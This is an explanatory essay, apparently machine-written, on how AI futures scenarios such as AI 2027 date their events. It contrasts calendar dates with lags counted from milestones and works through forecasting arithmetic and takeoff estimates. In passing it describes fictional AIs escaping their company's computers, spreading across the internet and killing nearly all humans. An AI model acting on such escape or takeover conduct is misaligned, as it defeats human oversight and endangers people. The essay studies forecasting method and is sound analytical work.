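# Calendar dates or milestones: two ways of keeping time in AI futures scenarios

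## Two ways to say when things happen

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go. Scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence follow AI systems as they match and then surpass people at mental work, along with the companies that build the systems and the governments that react. Authors have to say when these things happen. Some give calendar dates, such as "March 2027", while others count from an event without dating it, as in "four months after AI research is automated".

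### Scenarios and forecasts

The modern scenario comes out of Cold War planning. As Galison recounts in *The Future of Scenarios* (2014), the American defense intellectual Herman Kahn developed and popularized the form, and in 1962 called it an attempt to "describe in more or less detail some hypothetical sequence of events". Kahn wrote stories about nuclear war because nobody had fought a thermonuclear war and there was little else to go on. Writing a story at least forced the analyst to consider particulars and how one side's move changes the other's. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell began adapting the method in the late 1960s.

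Climate researchers also use scenarios, and they define the word more precisely. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached. A forecast, by contrast, describes the outcome its author considers most likely.

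A probability forecast gives the chances of one event happening by different dates. In 2021 the forecaster Eli Lifland held views close to a published estimate that gave transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. The figures come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a record kept by AI Futures Project, the small research nonprofit where Lifland works. They don't cover who builds the AI or what happens after it arrives.

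Forecasters often summarize such a spread as a single year, usually the mode or the median. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster puts 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028, 10% on 2029 and 8% on 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the running total (20%, 35%, 45%, 53%) first passes 50%. Forecasts of AI are often lopsided in this way, because an event can come at most a few years early but many decades late.

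*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most closely documented AI scenario, blurs the IPCC's distinction between a scenario and a forecast. It tells a month-by-month story of the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the story as their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy, but they acknowledged that so much concrete detail meant showing "one of many possible futures". The title used the single year they thought most likely, and they explained in a note added in November 2025 that their medians had been somewhat later.

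Lifland, one of the five authors, described the compromise behind this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes the whole less likely to come true. For instance, they chose a specific set of goals for the fictional AIs, though Lifland recalled giving that choice a chance of only 10% or 20%. They also could not simply write down the most likely event at every step. If each month has a 3% chance of something very strange, the most likely version of any given month is a normal one, so a story made of such months contains nothing strange. But the chance of at least one strange event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three, if the months are independent. Lifland thought *AI 2027* had probably erred on the side of too little strangeness.

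Other authors do not try to predict the likely future, so the year in a scenario's title can be a target rather than a guess. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, laid out five different futures to help policymakers decide under deep uncertainty. AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, which it called a recommendation, not a prediction. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The IPCC calls this type a normative scenario, which describes a future chosen in advance and the actions needed to reach or avoid it.

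Writers of AI scenarios give reasons close to Kahn's for telling a story, even though a table of probabilities is easier to defend. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their task to predicting how a third world war would go. They thought it worth attempting because, as when armed forces game out an invasion of Taiwan, working through the whole scenario turns up questions and connections nobody had noticed. Lifland complained to AXRP that many people talked of an AI takeover but few had worked out what one would look like. He also thought that a story feels more real to a wide audience than an argument does, and that it gives critics something definite to disagree with.

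Writing a scenario can reveal what its writers assume. The team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, did not have to be solved during a pause of two or three months. They found none that seemed realistic, because a longer pause required geopolitical assumptions they did not believe. This is evidence more about the team's assumptions than about the world, but a probability alone would not have revealed them.

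### Dates and elapsed time

*AI 2027* is a calendar-dated scenario, meaning that it assigns events to named years or months. It covers 2025 and 2026 in stretches of several months, and 2027 month by month. In January 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is training a system called Agent-2. In February, China steals it. In March, its successor, Agent-3, becomes a superhuman coder, meaning it does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many cheap copies. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies at once. By April, the company's safety team is trying to make sure Agent-3 has not picked up goals of its own.

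A milestone-indexed scenario places its events by the time elapsed since a stated event, whose own date is left open. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a 2022 short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, does this in its headings. It opens "In A.D. 20XX", when a researcher launches a routine training run. The story never specifies the year, but its headings mark the time from there: 1 second, 1 minute, 1 hour, 1 day, 1 week, 1 month. Under "1 Day" the AI copies itself out of the company's computers, and by the end of "1 Week" it has spread across the internet and outgrown every human defense. Headings for a year, a decade and a century follow, with no text beneath them.

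Three terms make the difference exact. The starting milestone is the event from which the count begins, here the launch of the training run. Its arrival date is the calendar date on which it happens. The lag is the time between the starting milestone and some later event. For any event in either kind of scenario, then,

date of the event = arrival date + lag.

Gwern supplies the lags and leaves the arrival date blank. *AI 2027* fills in everything.

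A training run is an unusual place to start a timeline. Much of the argument about AI and time concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating some or all of AI research to far exceeding human ability. The event that begins takeoff is an obvious starting milestone. In *AI 2027*, that event is the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027. Superintelligence follows about a year later, as Lifland summarized it for AXRP. The spacing of the milestones in between is based partly on a separate takeoff forecast.

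### "In two years"

A third way to give a time is to count from the present, and readers confuse it with both of the others. The title of Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) is an example. The story begins in early 2025, so the two years end around early 2027. But a reader who sees the title in December 2026 and doesn't check when Clymer wrote it will count to December 2028, almost two years too late.

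*AI 2027* reports in its introduction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) "within the next 5 years". Readers can tell that this period ends in April 2030 only because the page is dated April 3, 2025.

A forecast that something will happen "in two years" is effectively a calendar date, because it counts from the day of writing, which anyone can look up. It expires when that date passes. A milestone-indexed claim such as "two years after AI research is automated" also gives a length of time and no year, but its two years start only once AI research is automated, which may be decades off or may never happen.

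Readers can convert a claim counted from the present into a calendar date by adding the interval to the date of writing, if that date was recorded. In February 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said he expected to need some money within three years because that was about when AGI would reach a 50% chance. When AI Futures Project compiled its authors' past forecasts, it recorded this remark as a median of 2027. The estimate that Lifland shared in 2021 gives each period in both forms, as in "within 15 years (by 2036)", so readers don't need to calculate the date.

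### Day 0

Counting from an event is familiar from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The virus reached countries at different times, so charts with calendar dates along the bottom made countries hit late look as if they had been hit lightly. Chart-makers solved this by counting days separately for each country. In the charts described in Mother Jones' *The United States Is Not a Coronavirus Outlier* (2020), Day 0 was the day a country passed 100 confirmed cases, and Italy, which was further along, served as the baseline. With the curves aligned, the other countries followed Italy's line a few days behind, with the United States as the one apparent exception. The University of Oxford's *Cumulative cases of COVID-19, by country* also counts from the hundredth case, after an original in the *Financial Times*. The sociologist Kieran Healy counted deaths from a threshold instead, and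 in late March, in *Covid 19 Tracking*, Healy (2020) called the result "the plot that everyone draws".

The same charts show a weakness of the method. When a country passes 100 *confirmed* cases depends on testing as well as infection, and the *Mother Jones* charts' author soon doubted the American exception because the country had so few test kits. Errors in measuring a threshold carry over into any timeline that starts from it.

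Unlike writers of AI scenarios, epidemiologists could watch the same process run in one country after another, and they could use Italy's curve to predict roughly what the next week would bring elsewhere. There is no earlier takeoff to observe, so anyone who writes that superintelligence arrives a year after the superhuman coder is estimating that lag.

Military planning is a closer parallel in this respect. Planners call the day of an attack D-Day and its hour H-Hour when they have not yet set the date or want to keep it secret. D+3 is three days after the attack begins, and H−3 is three hours before. Every unit can learn its part before anyone knows the date, and the timetable stays the same if the attack is postponed. AI scenarios can also use the minus sign to place events before their starting milestone.

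### Spacing and position

The same conversion works for any dated timeline. The table below shows when some events in *AI 2027* happen relative to the superhuman coder, and what their dates would be if that milestone came in March 2030, a date picked only for illustration.

| Event in *AI 2027* | Printed date | Time from superhuman coder | Same spacing, coder in March 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain is training Agent-2 | January 2027 | 2 months before | January 2030 |
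| China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | 1 month before | February 2030 |
| Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | March 2027 | 0 | March 2030 |
| The US president has seen an early Agent-3 | May 2027 | 2 months after | May 2030 |
| AI kills nearly all humans (in the ending where the race continues) | 2030 | about 3 years after | 2033 |

The printed dates contain two separate claims, one about the order and spacing of the events and one about their position in the calendar. The theft, for example, comes a month before the superhuman coder. The calendar position is set by a single number, the arrival date. The last column keeps only the order and spacing. A reader who does not expect a superhuman coder before 2035 can still believe that superintelligence would follow within a year of it. Another reader might have accepted March 2027 for the coder but expected the rest to take a decade.

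Forecasters do adjust the two separately. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland corrected the output of a computer model he had helped build in January 2026. He put his median for the automated coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than the AI, about a year and a half later than the model did. He put his median for AGI about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy and so, in his view, made takeoff too slow. These corrections shortened the gap between the two medians by about three years. Someone who followed only the AGI date would have seen the forecast move earlier and missed that the automated coder had moved later.

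Calendar dates and milestones are harder to separate in a finished story than in a table. Lifland told AXRP that moving the events of *AI 2027* to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and so would making takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow. The team made few changes of either kind, even though Kokotajlo's own median had moved later by the time they published.

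## What each kind of scenario commits its author to

In symbols, the date D of an event is the arrival date M of the starting milestone plus the lag L:

D = M + L.

A calendar-dated scenario commits its author to both M and L, while a milestone-indexed scenario commits its author only to L, and only if the starting milestone has happened.

A mistake about M carries into every later date. If the superhuman coder comes 18 months later than a dated scenario has it, every date after that is 18 months too early, even if all the lags are right. In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review of the scenario *AI 2027* by MIRI researcher Max Harms. A commenter on the LessWrong copy compared the scenario to an hour-by-hour schedule for the year after next, which becomes useless as soon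 as its owner has to move to another city for work. Harms agreed that the timeline would not survive unexpected breakthroughs or setbacks, but replied that a forecast only has to be its makers' best guess, while a good plan has to work in many possible futures.

Since nobody knows M or L exactly, an author has a spread of probabilities for each. The chance that the event falls in year t is

P(D = t) = Σₘ P(M = m) × P(L = t − m | M = m),

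where m runs over the possible arrival years and the vertical bar means "given that". Superintelligence could arrive in 2030, for example, three years after a coder in 2027, or two years after a coder in 2028, and so on. The formula multiplies the chance of each arrival year by the chance of the lag it would need, then adds the results. A milestone-indexed scenario deals only with the second factor.

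The same beliefs can give a dated story and a conditional story very different probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 and, if it does, a 40% chance that superintelligence follows in under a year. A dated story in which both things happen has a probability of 12% (0.30 × 0.40). The conditional story, which begins "if the coder arrives in 2027", has a probability of 40%.

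### A likelier claim can say less

The 40% does not make the conditional story a better forecast. Suppose a second invented forecaster agrees about the lag but gives the coder only a 5% chance of arriving in 2027. The two forecasters still agree on the conditional story, but one gives the dated story a 12% chance and the other gives it 2%. An official deciding whether safety rules have to be ready by 2027 needs to know which forecaster is right about M, and the conditional story doesn't help with that.

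Weakening a claim can make it more probable. "Superintelligence will come at some point after the superhuman coder" is close to certain if superintelligence comes, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. A low-probability forecast can still be a good one. If someone gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 12% chance and about twelve happen, the forecasts were good.

Dated forecasts often have their own, less prominent conditions. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, published with *AI 2027*, assumes no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious break in supply chains. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later set of forecasts from the same group, gives dates assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who wants the unconditional probability of a superhuman coder by a given year has to lower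 the forecast probabilities to allow for wars, regulation and other disruptions, and deciding how much to lower them is more a political judgment than a technical one.

### How much of the uncertainty lies in the arrival date

The standard deviation of a forecast measures how far outcomes typically fall from their average, and the variance is its square. For a date made of two parts,

Var(D) = Var(M) + Var(L) + 2Cov(M, L).

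The last term, the covariance, is positive if late arrivals tend to go with long lags and negative if they tend to go with short ones. It is zero if M and L are independent.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the standard deviation is 3 years for M and 1 year for L. If the two are independent, the variance of D is 9 + 1 = 10, and its standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2 years. Nearly all of this comes from M, since knowing L exactly would only reduce the standard deviation to 3 years. An author who counts from the milestone faces only the uncertainty in L, which has a standard deviation of 1 year. If M and L have a correlation of 0.5, their covariance is 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5, so the variance of D is 9 + 1 + 3 = 13 and its standard deviation rises to about 3.6 years.

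These numbers favor the milestone-indexed scenario because they treat the lag as easy to predict. The lag forecast behind *AI 2027* was far less certain. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and put their median for superintelligence at April 2028, 13 months later. Their 80% interval, the range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true date, ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100. So even with M fixed to the month, the 80% interval for the lag runs from three months to more than 70 years. The standard deviation is a poor summary of such a wide range, because a few enormous lags dominate it. An author who leaves the arrival date blank but has superintelligence follow within a year is still making a bold claim.

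### When the lag depends on the arrival date

The table in the previous section moved the superhuman coder from March 2027 to March 2030 and kept the gaps between milestones the same. That is legitimate only if the gaps do not depend on when the superhuman coder arrives, and there are good reasons to think they do.

The date when a milestone arrives is evidence of how hard the next one will be to reach. In the takeoff forecast, the step after the superhuman coder is the superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best human AI researcher's whole job, not only the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that most obstacles that would rule out such a researcher in 2027 would also rule out the coder that year. If the coder does arrive in 2027, that is evidence that few of these obstacles exist and that the next step will be quick. If it arrives in 2035 instead, something has delayed it by eight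 years and may delay the researcher too.

This would make the covariance positive, but it could also be negative. If companies kept buying chips throughout the delay, a coder that arrived late would have far more computing power to work with, and takeoff might be faster as a result.

Dependence in either direction changes what a milestone-indexed author can claim. Take the first invented forecaster again, who gave a 40% chance to a lag under a year if the coder comes in 2027. Suppose this forecaster is sure that the coder will come eventually, and gives a short lag only a 20% chance if it comes after 2027. Averaged over all arrival dates, the chance of a lag under a year is

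0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.26.

A scenario that leaves the year open has a 26% chance of getting its lag right. To claim a 40% chance, the author has to specify that the story is about a coder in 2027, which ties the scenario to the calendar again.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that limited funding could also turn a short delay into a long one. If current growth in spending is enough to produce a superhuman coder by 2027, one might well arrive by then. If the same growth had to continue until 2028, the money could run out first, and on some financial models AGI would not come until the mid-2030s or later. The critique points out that OpenAI's forecast research budget for 2028, $183 billion, is larger than all the venture capital invested in enterprise software worldwide in 2024, $155 billion. It argues that investors want profits and would not keep paying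 just because AGI was close.

One of the scenario's authors, replying to the critique, was "very skeptical" that the cliff would be so steep. If AGI is close in 2027, the author expected revenue to rise and investment to continue, "even if the rate slows down some". The argument is mainly about M, but takeoff needs funding too. Even on the milder view, a delay could grow from one milestone to the next. Anyone who moves a 2027 scenario to 2032 has to explain how the five extra years are funded.

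The people and governments in the story change as well. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if AI transforms the world in 2035 or later, it will do so in a world quite different from today's. Geopolitics will have shifted, AI may already have put many people out of work, and public feeling about it may have changed. One of Kokotajlo's later forecasts implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. That makes a 72% chance that the current administration will be gone by then. If the coder comes in March 2030, the president who sees an early Agent-3 that May will be whoever won the 2028 election, and may not react as the president in *AI 2027* does.

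A milestone-indexed scenario can therefore fit some calendar years better than others, even though it contains no dates. Its author estimates the lags between milestones with a particular world in mind, usually the world at the time of writing, and those lags become less reliable the further the arrival date is from that period. Authors can reduce this problem by stating the range of arrival dates for which they think the lags hold.

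They can also forecast M and L together. In April 2025 the *AI 2027* team forecast the automated coder's arrival and takeoff separately, and the takeoff forecast covered only one arrival month. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both forecasts with one model that covers the automated coder and superintelligence. In principle, readers can look up a separate lag for each arrival date in a joint model.

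### How a story runs ahead of its author's median

An author who gives a year has to decide which one, and the most likely year can be well before the median. According to Harms, when *AI 2027* appeared, predictions for AGI on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold both peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. A story set in the peak year was about four years ahead of the date by which those forecasters gave AGI an even chance of arriving.

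Harms summed up the problem as "Mode ≠ Median" and traced part of it to the way people write scenarios. The *AI 2027* team wrote one period, asked what would most plausibly come next, and wrote that. Plans made this way are prone to what psychologists call the planning fallacy, in which each step looks reasonable but the whole takes far longer than planned. Harms listed events that such a plan leaves out, such as tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan or the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. Some surprises would speed AI up, such as Harms's example of a hardware breakthrough, but not by as much as strict regulation or a collapse of civilization could slow it down.

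In a third invented example, the most likely story does not end on the most likely date. Suppose a scenario has ten steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of taking one month and a 20% chance of taking six. An author who picks the more likely option every time writes a story that lasts ten months. No other single story is as likely, but its probability is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so there is an 89% chance that events will take longer. The story in which only the third step is slow, for instance, has a probability of under 3%. But there are 45 different ways for exactly two steps to be slow, and together they have a probability of 30%. That makes 20 months the most likely total, and it is also the median.

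Harms wrote that the story in *AI 2027*, in which humans lose control at the end of 2027, was more likely than any other particular story, but that the median was "probably around 2030 or 2031". Like Lifland, Harms thought the story had too few strange events. Harms predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight because some unlikely event it had not allowed for would happen. Harms saw no way around this, but wished the authors had made that prediction more prominently themselves.

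A commenter on *Broad Timelines* defended the step-by-step method. The commenter might estimate that a project will take six months, but a written list of its steps would add up to four. The other two months allow for delays, some expected and some not. The six-month figure is better for planning around the project, while the four-month list is easier for a colleague to follow and criticize. This is a fair case for writing the faster story, provided readers know which figure they have been given.

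The planning fallacy better explains why *AI 2027* runs so smoothly than why it is set in 2027. One of its authors wrote in the replies to *Comments on AI 2027* that the team chose the year because it was Kokotajlo's median when they started. When his median moved to early 2028, they kept the story's dates, partly to avoid rewriting it and partly because 2027 seemed about as defensible. All five authors still thought a superhuman coder was most likely to arrive in roughly 2027, and each gave at least about a 20% chance of it arriving by then, with Kokotajlo giving nearly 50%. The author who gave this account granted that the team perhaps should have pushed the dates back anyway.

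Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 partly "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a 20% chance that events move at least that quickly.

In the discussion of Ord's essay, one of the authors later proposed a rule for cases like this. Setting a story in the most likely year is fine if that year lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the author's forecast and the author is open about the choice. (The 15th percentile is the date by which the event has a 15% chance of having happened.) The commenter who had raised the matter was not persuaded and would have set the story in 2029 or 2030, given that one author's median was 2028 and another's was 2031.

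By that rule, 2027 was an acceptable year for the superhuman coder, since the authors' chances of its arriving by then ranged from about 20% to nearly 50%. Superintelligence arrives in the story in December 2027, nine months after the coder. The median lag in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast was 13 months, so a lag of nine months or less had a chance below 50%. If the same holds for a coder arriving at any time in 2027, Kokotajlo's chance of a coder by the end of that year followed by superintelligence within nine months was below 25%. For an author who gave the coder 20%, it was below 10%, which is too low for the rule. The forecast assumed no growth in the computing power used for training, and such growth would shorten the lag. Even so, the story used an earlier date for the coder and a shorter lag than its authors' medians, and the title reflects only the earlier date.

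## Building a clock that starts from automated AI research

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a 13-month lag between the superhuman coder and superintelligence by dividing it into three gaps, separated by two intermediate milestones. For each gap, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, and then how much faster the work would go with it.

They counted only improvements in software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI. A better algorithm can go into the next AI almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. So they assumed that the computing power available for training stays constant after the coder arrives.

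### Four milestones

Under the full definition of the superhuman coder, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human researchers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. At this stage, people still choose most of the experiments and interpret the results. The superhuman AI researcher does that work too, at the same speed and in the same numbers.

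The next milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland defined it as an AI that is twice as far above the best researcher at a leading AI company as that researcher is above the median one. They measured these distances as ratios, so doubling a distance means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median, the AI has to be nine times as good as the best. Artificial superintelligence meets a similar standard in every kind of mental work.

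Each milestone has an AI R&D progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up research. At a multiplier of 5, the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. The table gives the forecast's main numbers beside the story's dates, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only research time to the next milestone | Forecast median date | Date in *AI 2027* |
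|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | none | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

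### From research time to calendar time

At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of human research would take 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 years, or about 10 months. At 25, it would take 0.16 years, or about 2 months. The answer must lie between the two because the AI improves as the research goes on.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had the multiplier rise exponentially from one milestone to the next. The calculation in this paragraph is a hand check on their forecast and not part of it. Suppose the multiplier grows by the same ratio with each equal share of the research. It is then about 6 during the first of the four research years, 9 during the second, 14 during the third and 20 during the fourth. Those years take roughly 2.0, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 months, which makes just under 5 months in all. In general, if people alone would need H years and the multiplier rises from m₀ to m₁,

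calendar time = (H / m₀) × (1 − m₀/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀).

The same principle applies to any process that speeds itself up. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) divides each small gain in ability by the speed of progress at that point, then adds up the results to get the time needed to reach a given level.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's own figure comes from a simulation that drew a different human-only time on each run. The simulation's median for the first gap was 0.3 years, a little under 4 months. The hand calculation gives a longer time mainly because it leaves out the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, in which case there is no gap. Including that chance lowers the hand-calculated median to about 4 months and gives a 90th percentile of 0.96 years, compared with 0.95 in the simulation.

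The formula also works for the other gaps. It converts the 19 years of research to 3.6 months and the 95 years to 1.9 months, which match the simulated medians of 0.3 and 0.16 years to within rounding. Kokotajlo and Lifland give 56 years as the top of the 80% range for the middle gap, but this is probably a mistake for 5.6. The formula converts 380 years of research to about 6 calendar years, and their date range for the superintelligent AI researcher ends in 2034.

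Dividing by a multiplier is valid only if both numbers refer to the same stage of research. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so an AI that would double the speed of today's research will not keep progress at twice today's pace for years. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast avoids this problem because it compares people and AIs who start from the same point, with the same discoveries left to make. The team's forecast of when the coder would arrive did make this mistake, which was one reason its dates were too early.

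### Where the estimates come from

The arithmetic is sound, so the forecast is as good as its inputs. The four-year estimate for the first gap combines several guesses. Besides the 15% chance of no gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 25% chance that the coder would lack only some skills it could learn from new training exercises without using much computing power. They thought people would need about two years to build those exercises. They gave a 30% chance that the training would take much more computing power, which researchers would have to free up elsewhere through better algorithms, and another 30% chance of a scientific obstacle, such as an AI that needs far too many examples to learn from. They estimated that either problem would take about five years to overcome.

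For the later gaps they used a rule of diminishing returns, in which each doubling of total research improves the AI by the same ratio. They assumed that it would take a total of 10 years of research at the 2025 rate to produce an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and 5 more to produce the superhuman AI researcher, which increases the total by a factor of 1.5. The gap from there to the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years of research at that rate.

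If the guess of 5 years were doubled to 10, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19. The last gap depends on that guess and another about how much harder superintelligence is. This sensitivity to guesses is how the upper end of a range reaches a million years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves thought was probably too high. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them.

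The multipliers are slightly better supported. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. They expected most of the benefit to come from using computing power better, by temporarily putting all of it behind the most urgent project, running smaller experiments, and catching bugs before they ruin a run. They estimated a range for each of these gains, made a small deduction because identical copies share blind spots, and got a combined speedup of 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. They used a multiplier of 5.

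The same approach gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected because it felt too high. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, which they said had "surprisingly converged", and they settled on 25. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods multiply by 2.5, a number derived from the same small survey. They had asked eight friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and 2.5 is its square root. The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 also extrapolate from these answers, to AIs far better than any researcher the friends had worked with.

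Some critics argue that no multiplier can get this high, because if a tenth of researchers' time goes to work that AI cannot speed up, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this limit holds only if the AI does the same research as people would. An AI that chose experiments ten times as valuable would make progress ten times faster even if no experiment ran any quicker. This is a good answer to the general objection, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on how far AI can surpass people at choosing experiments, a skill known as research taste.

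Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the multipliers as exact in their published ranges because they did not have time to model the uncertainty. For the first gap, this uncertainty matters less than the human-only time. The formula gives about 6 months with a coder multiplier of 3.4 and about 3 months with a multiplier of 10. The team also consulted four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whose combined estimate for that gap was somewhat longer, at 0.55 years.

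In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and is highly uncertain. They thought any forecast of takeoff would have to rely on judgment, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

### The forecast and the story

The story's dates stay within a month of the forecast's medians until the last step, when superintelligence arrives four months early. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that they kept adjusting the forecast after they had settled the order of events in the story. Given their uncertainty, they considered the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

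The story's nine months from coder to superintelligence is also the sum of the three median gaps (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.76 years). The median for the whole period is longer, because a long delay in any one gap makes the total long. A story that gives every gap its median length will therefore tend to finish early, as the story of ten one-month steps did.

*AI 2027* therefore contains a milestone-indexed scenario, tied to the calendar only by the assumption that the coder arrives in March 2027. The lags would change somewhat if the coder arrived in another year, because the estimates count 10 years of accumulated research up to about early 2027, and the multipliers assume the staff and computing power that the team projected for OpenBrain at that time. The additional research would have only a small effect. If the coder arrived in 2030, the starting total would be 13 years instead of 10, and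 the rule of diminishing returns would shorten the middle gap from 19 research years to 16.5, which saves about two weeks with the same multipliers. Three more years of buying chips could change the lags much more, but the size of that change can't be estimated from a forecast that holds computing power constant.

### A clock that starts later

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts time from the point when AI can do all the work of AI research, so that it could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, gave no date for this milestone and noted only that many researchers expect such systems in the coming years or decades.

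On Kokotajlo and Lifland's list, this milestone is closest to the superhuman AI researcher, since people still choose most experiments at the superhuman coder stage. Forethought concluded that dramatically more advanced AI could follow "within months". The forecast behind *AI 2027* sounds similar, but it starts counting earlier, from the superhuman coder. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians, the superhuman AI researcher arrives about four months after the coder, and at the top of their 80% range it arrives a year after.

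Forethought also held hardware constant but asked the more basic question of whether progress would speed up or slow down. Better software means more and better automated researchers, who improve the software further, but each discovery makes the next one harder. The outcome depends on what Kokotajlo and Lifland call *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total effort put into it. If *r* is above 1, each doubling in quality comes sooner than the one before, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

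To estimate this balance, Forethought compared the speed of past software progress with the growth in research effort. Published estimates implied that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every 8 months, and the cost of running one halves about every 4 months. Forethought settled on a halving time of roughly 6 months for both. It judged that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put *r* above 1.

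Kokotajlo and Lifland were more confident of an acceleration. They put *r* at about 4, while Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought analysis, had a best guess of 1.2 in work that was then forthcoming. Kokotajlo and Lifland traced the disagreement to what counts as an improvement. Davidson mainly measured how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old result, then doubled that figure to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought doubling was not enough, because some new algorithms do things the old ones could not do with any amount of computing power. Forethought agreed that new abilities may matter more than efficiency, but found them much harder to measure. Nobody has a good way to settle the disagreement, so the higher estimate of *r* rests mostly on judgment about the value of abilities that haven't been measured.

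Forethought saw two main obstacles to an intelligence explosion. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. It thought researchers could find ways around both, since better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

Ord gives the second obstacle more weight. He calls the time it takes an AI to produce its successor the generation time, and shows that growth cannot go to infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. With a fixed generation time, progress could still be faster than exponential. But if each new AI takes three months to train, several generations cannot fit into less than two months, as the last gap in the takeoff forecast, with its 95 years' worth of research, might seem to require. Kokotajlo and Lifland got around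 this by having OpenBrain, in the story, mostly stop retraining its AIs from scratch once it has the superhuman coder.

In late 2026, it was still an open question whether automating AI research could compress years of progress into months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI as on track to automate most AI research within a few years, but calls the evidence for such a speedup preliminary.

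### The AI Futures Model

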